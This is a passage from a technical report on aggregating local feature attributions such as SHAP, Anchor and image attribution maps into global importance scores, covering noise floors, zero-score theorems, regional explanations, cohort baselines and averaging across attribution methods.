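In one group of eight requests, dividing the energy according to tokens assigned 356 joules to a request with a long prompt, but its Shapley value was 127 joules. Measurement noise is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Two other requests had Shapley values of 316 and 324 joules. By the formula used for the Amazon reviews, this 8-joule difference would be twice its standard deviation only if the measurement noise were below about 12 joules, or 0.9% of the group's total.

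The noise floor also limits how precisely anyone can evaluate a new method. If the energy of every subset had independent random noise equal to 1% of the group's total, the eight Shapley values would have an expected error of about 1.6%. StepSplit, the method Luo and colleagues propose, had errors as low as 0.4%. Confirming such a small error on a group of eight would require noise well below 1%.

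The noise floor is easier to estimate when there are many features. With two complete runs, the typical noise in one score is the root-mean-square difference between the runs divided by √2. This estimate is very rough for a single feature, but pooling 100 features with similar and roughly independent noise makes it accurate to about 7%. Repeating the run once is therefore enough to show whether the small scores are distinguishable from noise.

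Two runs also show how well a perfect method could do against a noisy reference. If the scores from the two runs have a correlation of 0.64, each run has a correlation of about √0.64, or 0.8, with the noise-free scores. A method that recovered the noise-free scores exactly would reach only about 0.8 against either run. With a single run, a researcher could mistake the gap between 0.8 and 1 for a fault in the method.

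## Averaging explanations over a dataset

Researchers often want to know which features a model relies on in general, so they average its local scores over many rows. The usual aggregate importance is the mean absolute score over *n* rows,

$$\Phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\big|$$

which is the default in the SHAP library, according to *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning* (2023). Scientists use it widely. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, list a wastewater study that used it to pick four of 32 features for closer analysis and a study of ageing that picked 20 of 48. A third study, which predicted alcohol misuse from brain images, called a feature significant if its average was at least twice the mean over all features.

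Averaging absolute attributions discards the direction of each effect, but the signed mean is often zero by construction. SHAP compares each row with a baseline, so if the same dataset supplies both, every feature in an additive model has a signed mean of exactly zero. For example, income may strongly affect a credit model's output, yet the positive scores of high-income applicants cancel the negative scores of low-income ones. The signed mean is useful mainly for a subgroup, such as refused applicants compared with all applicants.

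### Noise that does not average out

Absolute values stop opposite effects from cancelling, but they also stop errors from cancelling. If the estimation error is normal with standard deviation *s*, a feature with no effect has an average absolute score of

$$s\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,s$$

The table uses s = 0.05 and assumes very many rows with independent errors.

| True effect of the feature | Signed mean | Absolute mean without noise | Absolute mean with noise |
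|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 in every row | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.047 |
| 0.03 in half the rows, −0.03 in the others | 0 | 0.03 | 0.047 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.040 |

Adding rows makes the last figure settle at 0.040, not at zero.

Suppose a model has ten features with an effect of 0.03 and 1,000 with none. With 100 rows, the average attributions of the useless features vary by about 0.003 around 0.040, and about six of them rank in the top ten by chance. With 1,000 rows, they vary by only about 0.001, and the ten real features almost certainly rank first. But a real feature still looks only 17% more important than a useless one, and the useless features together account for 99% of the total attribution.

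More rows can't correct the ranking if some features have noisier scores than others. A useless feature with noise level s = 0.06 has an average score of 0.048, which ranks it above a real feature with s = 0.05. If the useless features' noise levels were normally distributed with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.01, about 190 of these features would outrank all ten real ones even with unlimited rows.

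Running the explainer twice with independent samples removes this bias. Instead of averaging absolute values, one can average the product of the two scores for each row:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\phi_i^{(1)}(x^{(k)})\,\phi_i^{(2)}(x^{(k)})$$

The errors in the two runs are unrelated, so the product of a feature's two attributions, averaged over the rows, estimates its mean squared true effect. That mean is 0.0009 for the real features and zero for the useless ones, however noisy their attributions are. With 1,000 rows, chance moves each estimate by only about 0.0001. Each run needs its own draw of baseline rows and coalitions, because an error shared by both runs would not average out.

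Repeating the explainer does not help when the model has learned noise. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) cites work showing that global SHAP scores can overstate the importance of uninformative features, especially those with many distinct values. For example, a decision tree can use a customer number to separate training rows that differ only by chance. One correction shrinks the scores on training rows when they do not match the scores on held-out rows. The paper's own correction penalises features whose importance is unstable, and it lowered the scores of uninformative features with many values. Both corrections suit questions about the data, but someone debugging the tree would want the original score, because the tree does split on the customer number.

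### What a confidence interval covers

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) states that no methods of statistical inference previously existed for the mean absolute or mean squared SHAP value. Inference is difficult partly because the usual normal approximations require a smooth function, and the absolute value has a corner at zero, where the scores of unimportant features lie. The paper smooths the function and shows how to tune the smoothing so that the confidence interval still applies to the original quantity.

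Many intervals and tests treat the trained model as fixed. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) tests a gene's importance by treating its Shapley values for different test patients as a sample, and notes that such a test leaves out uncertainty in the trained model. More test patients would narrow the interval around this model's use of a gene, but in the leukaemia data described earlier, another split of the same patients produced a model that used other genes.

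Researchers still often read such averages as facts about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. They then simulated data with known relationships and checked whether the explanations recovered the direction and relative strength of each feature's effect. The explanations were reasonably accurate on average, but their accuracy varied widely, and some were poor even when the model predicted well. Among the properties of the data, correlation between features was the main cause of poor explanations.

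Wang and colleagues found that agreement between the explanations of equally accurate models was a more useful warning sign than agreement between their predictions. They recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them.

### Grouping rows by their rankings

An average can hide differences in how a model treats different rows. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, group similar explanations and report one typical explanation per group. Their method, GAM, takes the absolute scores in each explanation, rescales them to add up to 1, and measures the distance between two explanations by comparing how they rank the features. It then searches for the explanation in each group that is closest to the others.

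One test of global attribution mapping (GAM), which groups similar explanations, used data in which feature A alone predicts the label for half of the rows and feature B alone predicts it for the rest. GAM found groups of 953 and 1,047 rows. The typical explanation gave A 93% of the importance in the first group and B 95% in the second. A single average over all rows would give each feature about half, which describes almost none of the predictions. When A was the predictive feature for 75% of the rows, GAM put 72% of the rows in the group whose typical explanation favored A.

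Two features are an easy case for this method. One of its distances is

$$\sum_i \pi_w(i)\,\sigma_w(i)\,\big(\pi(i)-\sigma(i)\big)^2$$

where π(i) and σ(i) are feature *i*'s ranks in the two lists, and π_w(i) and σ_w(i) are its rescaled scores. Suppose ten real features share half of the importance equally and 1,000 useless features share the other half. Shuffling the ranks of the ten real features adds about 0.4 to the distance. Shuffling the useless ones adds about 42, because a useless feature can move hundreds of places. The groups could then mostly reflect noise. Keeping only the features whose scores exceed the noise floor would avoid this.

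Rescaling also removes the size of the total effect. A prediction that barely differs from the baseline then counts as much in the average as one that differs greatly, even though its attributions may be mostly noise.

### A zero on every row

A researcher who drops a feature with an average score of zero assumes that the model doesn't use it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that this assumption can be false even without estimation error. In their main example, the data lie on a ring in two dimensions. The model's output changes with the first feature along the ring, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on it.

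This happens because interventional SHAP also evaluates the model off the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the model's outputs there to cancel the feature's effect on the ring. They could find them with a linear program because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs.

Readers can check a smaller example by hand. The first feature is A, B or C, the second is 0 or 1, and the data contain three equally common combinations.

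| Combination | Occurs in the data | Model's output | SHAP value of the first feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| B, 0 | Yes | −1 | 0 |
| C, 1 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| A, 1 | No | −5 | −3 |
| B, 1 | No | 5 | 3 |
| C, 0 | No | 0 | 0 |

For the row (A, 0), the first feature's Shapley value is the average of two changes in the expected output. When the second feature is already known, the average output over A, B and C is 0, and learning the first feature raises it by 1. When nothing is known, the average output is also 0, and learning that the first feature is A changes it to (2·1 − 5)/3 = −1, because the second feature is 0 in two-thirds of the data. The average of 1 and −1 is zero, so the Shapley value is zero, even though the first feature is needed to tell the row with output 1 from the row with output −1.

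#### The theorem and the shuffled table

Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as the set of all combinations of values that the features take separately. It has six members here, and for the ring it is the surrounding square. They proved that a feature's SHAP values are zero everywhere on the extended support if and only if the model's output does not depend on that feature there.

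The proposed remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table separately, then use the shuffled table as both the baseline and the rows to explain. This preserves each feature's distribution but removes its dependence on the other features. In the small example, it raises the first feature's average absolute score from 0 to 0.67.

They also cover scores that are small but not zero. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1 and the feature's average on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, some function *g* that ignores the feature satisfies

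$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-g)^2\big] < d^2\varepsilon$$

where the expectation is over shuffled rows. A constant guess of 0.5 already has a squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is informative only for ε below 0.25/d². That is 0.0025 for ten features but 0.00000025 for a thousand, far below any realistic estimation error.

The factor d² covers the worst case, in which a feature acts only through an interaction of all *d* features and receives 1/d of it. Most models are probably less extreme. Features are independent after shuffling, so a feature's Shapley value is its own effect plus an equal share of each interaction it takes part in, as in the Gaussian process calculation earlier. If no interaction involves more than *k* features, the same reasoning gives a bound of k²ε. With only pairwise interactions, the bound is 4ε for any number of features.

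A version of the theorem applies directly to KernelSHAP. It adds a term for the gap between the values from a finite run and those KernelSHAP would reach with unlimited data, which need not be true Shapley values. Random error with mean zero can only raise the expected absolute score, so it tends to make this test keep useless features rather than drop useful ones.

#### What shuffling costs

The guarantee covers shuffled rows, many of which could never occur. Shuffling a medical table can produce a pregnant man or a two-year-old with forty years of smoking. In the small example, the entire score of 0.67 comes from combinations absent from the data. The score is a good reason not to drop the feature, but it doesn't measure how much the feature matters to real predictions.

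A small error on shuffled rows can also hide a large error on real ones. Suppose a table has ten pairs of identical yes/no columns, with all real combinations equally likely. After shuffling, all ten pairs still match in only one row out of 1,024. So if the mean squared error is 0.0001 over the shuffled rows, it could be as high as about 0.1 over the real ones.

The ring model is also artificial, since its outputs off the ring were chosen to hide the feature. The theorem doesn't show how often ordinary training hides a feature this way. Deliberate concealment is a more practical concern. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who made an unfair model look fair by using its behaviour outside the data.

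Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for removing features, and that scientists mostly use averaged explanations to choose features for further study. Retraining the model without a feature and comparing accuracy on held-out data tests the removal on real rows, although the retrained model may rely on a correlated feature instead.

### Words and pixels

Most words are missing from most documents, whereas every row of a table has a value in every column, so the average for a word depends on whether it covers all documents or only those that contain the word. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) shows that both choices cause problems. The paper uses Anchor, a method that marks a word if the classifier's decision usually stays the same when that word is kept and others are replaced at random.

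Adding up each word's marks across the dataset favours frequent words. "The" occurs so often that even rare false marks give it a high total. Dividing by the number of occurrences favours rare words, since a word that appears once and is marked once gets the maximum score. Taking the square root of the total, as in one earlier proposal, doesn't change the ranking.

Mor and colleagues instead assume that a mark is genuine with probability α. Let A⁺ be the number of marked occurrences of a word in documents of a given class, and A⁻ the number of unmarked ones. They score the word by

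$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^+}{\sum A^+} - \Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\Big)\frac{A^-}{\sum A^-}$$

where the sums run over all words. The second term subtracts the marks that a common word would collect by accident. The table applies the three rules to invented counts from 100,000 word occurrences, of which 2,000 are marked, with α = 0.5.

| Word | Occurrences | Marked | Total | Share marked | Probabilistic score |
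|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| "Christmas" | 200 | 160 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| A misspelling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

Only the last rule puts "Christmas" first. The result depends on α, which the user has to choose. With α = 1, every mark counts as genuine and "the" ranks first again.

In a spam-detection example, Mor and colleagues' faster version of this method produced a better word list within seconds than plain totals or shares did in ten minutes. They judged a list by removing its words from every document and measuring the average fall in the classifier's confidence. This test favours common words, because a word that occurs in one document can change only one prediction. It works for finding the words that matter most across the dataset, but would miss a rare word that always causes an error.

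Pixels raise a different problem, because a pixel can show a boat in one photograph and sky in the next. Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu (2021), in *Global explainability in aligned image modalities*, therefore average attribution maps only for images whose parts line up. They used retinal scans and flipped the images of right eyes so that the optic disc was in about the same place in every scan. Attributions for glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, should then concentrate around the disc.

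The average includes only attribution maps for scans that showed the disease. Each map is weighted by the model's confidence, because maps for unconfident predictions were very noisy. This makes the average clearer but gives little weight to cases the model missed, so a shortcut that causes missed diagnoses could be hard to see in it.

### Regions between local and global

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, propose a middle course between explaining one row and averaging over all of them. Consider their model

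$$f = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0 \\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

with independent features spread evenly between −1 and 1. For a row with x₆ ≤ 0, the Shapley value of x₁ is 0.75x₁ and that of x₃ is 0.25x₃. The second is not zero because coalitions without x₆ average over both branches. If x₁ = 0.2 and x₃ = 0.9, the feature from the unused branch scores 0.225 and the one the model added scores 0.15. A global average treats the four features as equally important, which is wrong for every row.

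Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO, first trains one model with all the features and one without each feature in turn. For each row, it records how much worse the prediction becomes when each feature is missing. Rows with similar lists of losses form a region, and each row's explanation is the average list for its region. A new row joins the region whose members are closest to it in the original features. Amoukou and Brunel proved that when a region lies entirely within one branch, the other branch does not affect its explanation.

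The table gives the average share of the features in the active branch that each method ranked near the top, over 50 runs.

| Method | Linear branches | Nonlinear branches | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO given the true regions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| One average over all rows | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

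SHAP's score of 0.41 for linear branches is hard to reconcile with the formulas above. If x₆ is left out of the ranking, exact Shapley values should find about 80% of the active features, and picking two of the four branch features at random would find half. The comparison also assumes that a good explanation ignores the unused branch, but SHAP compares each row with the average row, which uses both branches.

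Losses can be the same in regions where the model behaves differently. For example, if a model outputs x₂ when x₁ is positive or zero and −x₂ otherwise, the squared losses don't distinguish the two cases. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding signed losses, which do distinguish them.

R-LOCO would be harder to use with many features. It needs an extra trained model for each feature, and the artificial tests had only six to ten features. It also assigns new rows to regions by distance, which is a poor way to distinguish rows when there are a thousand independent features. Each region needs enough rows for a stable average, so using smaller regions brings back some of the noise that averaging was meant to reduce.

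### Pooling hospitals or other cohorts

Aggregate importance depends on who is in the dataset, even if the model stays the same. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows mathematically that, when SHAP explains a model's log-odds, a feature's global importance is proportional to its coefficient times its standard deviation. Age will therefore be less important at a hospital whose patients are similar in age than at one with a wider age range, although both use the same model.

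Differences between cohorts matter as well as the spread within each one. Suppose one risk model adds 0.1 to the log-odds for each year of age. Two hospitals have the same number of patients, with average ages of 40 and 70 and a standard deviation of 10 years in each. A blood marker has the same distribution in both.

| Feature | Each hospital with its own baseline | Scores combined from the two hospitals | Patients combined first, with one baseline |
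|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.56 |
| Blood marker | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The blood marker ranks above age within each hospital, but age ranks first when the researcher combines the patients before running SHAP. The combined baseline has an average age of 55, so nearly everyone's age is now far from the average. For a 60-year-old, age scores 2 against the first hospital's patients, −1 against the second's and 0.5 against both together.

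Rankings computed with separate baselines reflect differences among patients within each hospital, while a ranking computed with a joint baseline also reflects differences between the hospitals. Before concluding that a model works differently in two hospitals, a researcher can explain the same patients against both baselines. Any systematic change in the explanations must come from the baselines, because the model and the patients are the same.

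SHAP values also depend on which model output they explain. If the model approves every applicant in a cohort and every possible combination of their features, all SHAP values for the yes-or-no decision are zero, while those for the log-odds may be large.

In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) show a related effect for a single prediction. They simulated three groups of patients and explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of the first group. When they changed the formula for the third group, one feature's score rose and the other's turned negative, although the model had not changed near the patient. The experiment changed the function as well as the data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a new baseline.

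Their alternative, VARSHAP, makes small random changes to the patient's features and measures how much knowing one feature reduces the resulting variation in the output. Its scores were more consistent when the distant group changed. But it sets the size of the random changes from each feature's variance in the training data. Pooling the two hospitals raises the variance of age from 100 to 325, so in a linear model, age's score for the same patient would more than triple. Fixing the size of the changes in advance would prevent this.

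### Averaging over methods

Averages over a dataset or over retrained models use one attribution method. A researcher can also average the scores from several methods for a single prediction by one model. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) choose the weights in such an average to optimise stability, faithfulness or both.

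For quality measures based on squared error, the error of a combined explanation equals the weighted average error of the individual methods minus a term for how much the methods disagree. The combination is therefore at least as good as the methods on average, but it can be worse than the best one. On the image network ResNet18, the average change in the attribution map after a small random edit was 0.96 for plain gradients, 0.48 for guided backpropagation and 0.53 for an equal average of the methods. Weights chosen for stability reduced it to 0.41.

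Guided backpropagation was the most stable single method in that comparison, even though it did badly in the randomization check described earlier. Choosing weights for stability can therefore favour a method that provides little information about the model. Choosing them for faithfulness avoids this problem more directly, but the weights then depend on how the faithfulness test removes features.

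An average over methods may also have no clear meaning. In the three-input example at the start of this report, the gradient is (1, 1, 1) and the Shapley values are (1, 0.5, 0.5). Their average, (1, 0.75, 0.75), is neither the model's slope at the input nor a division of the output among the features.
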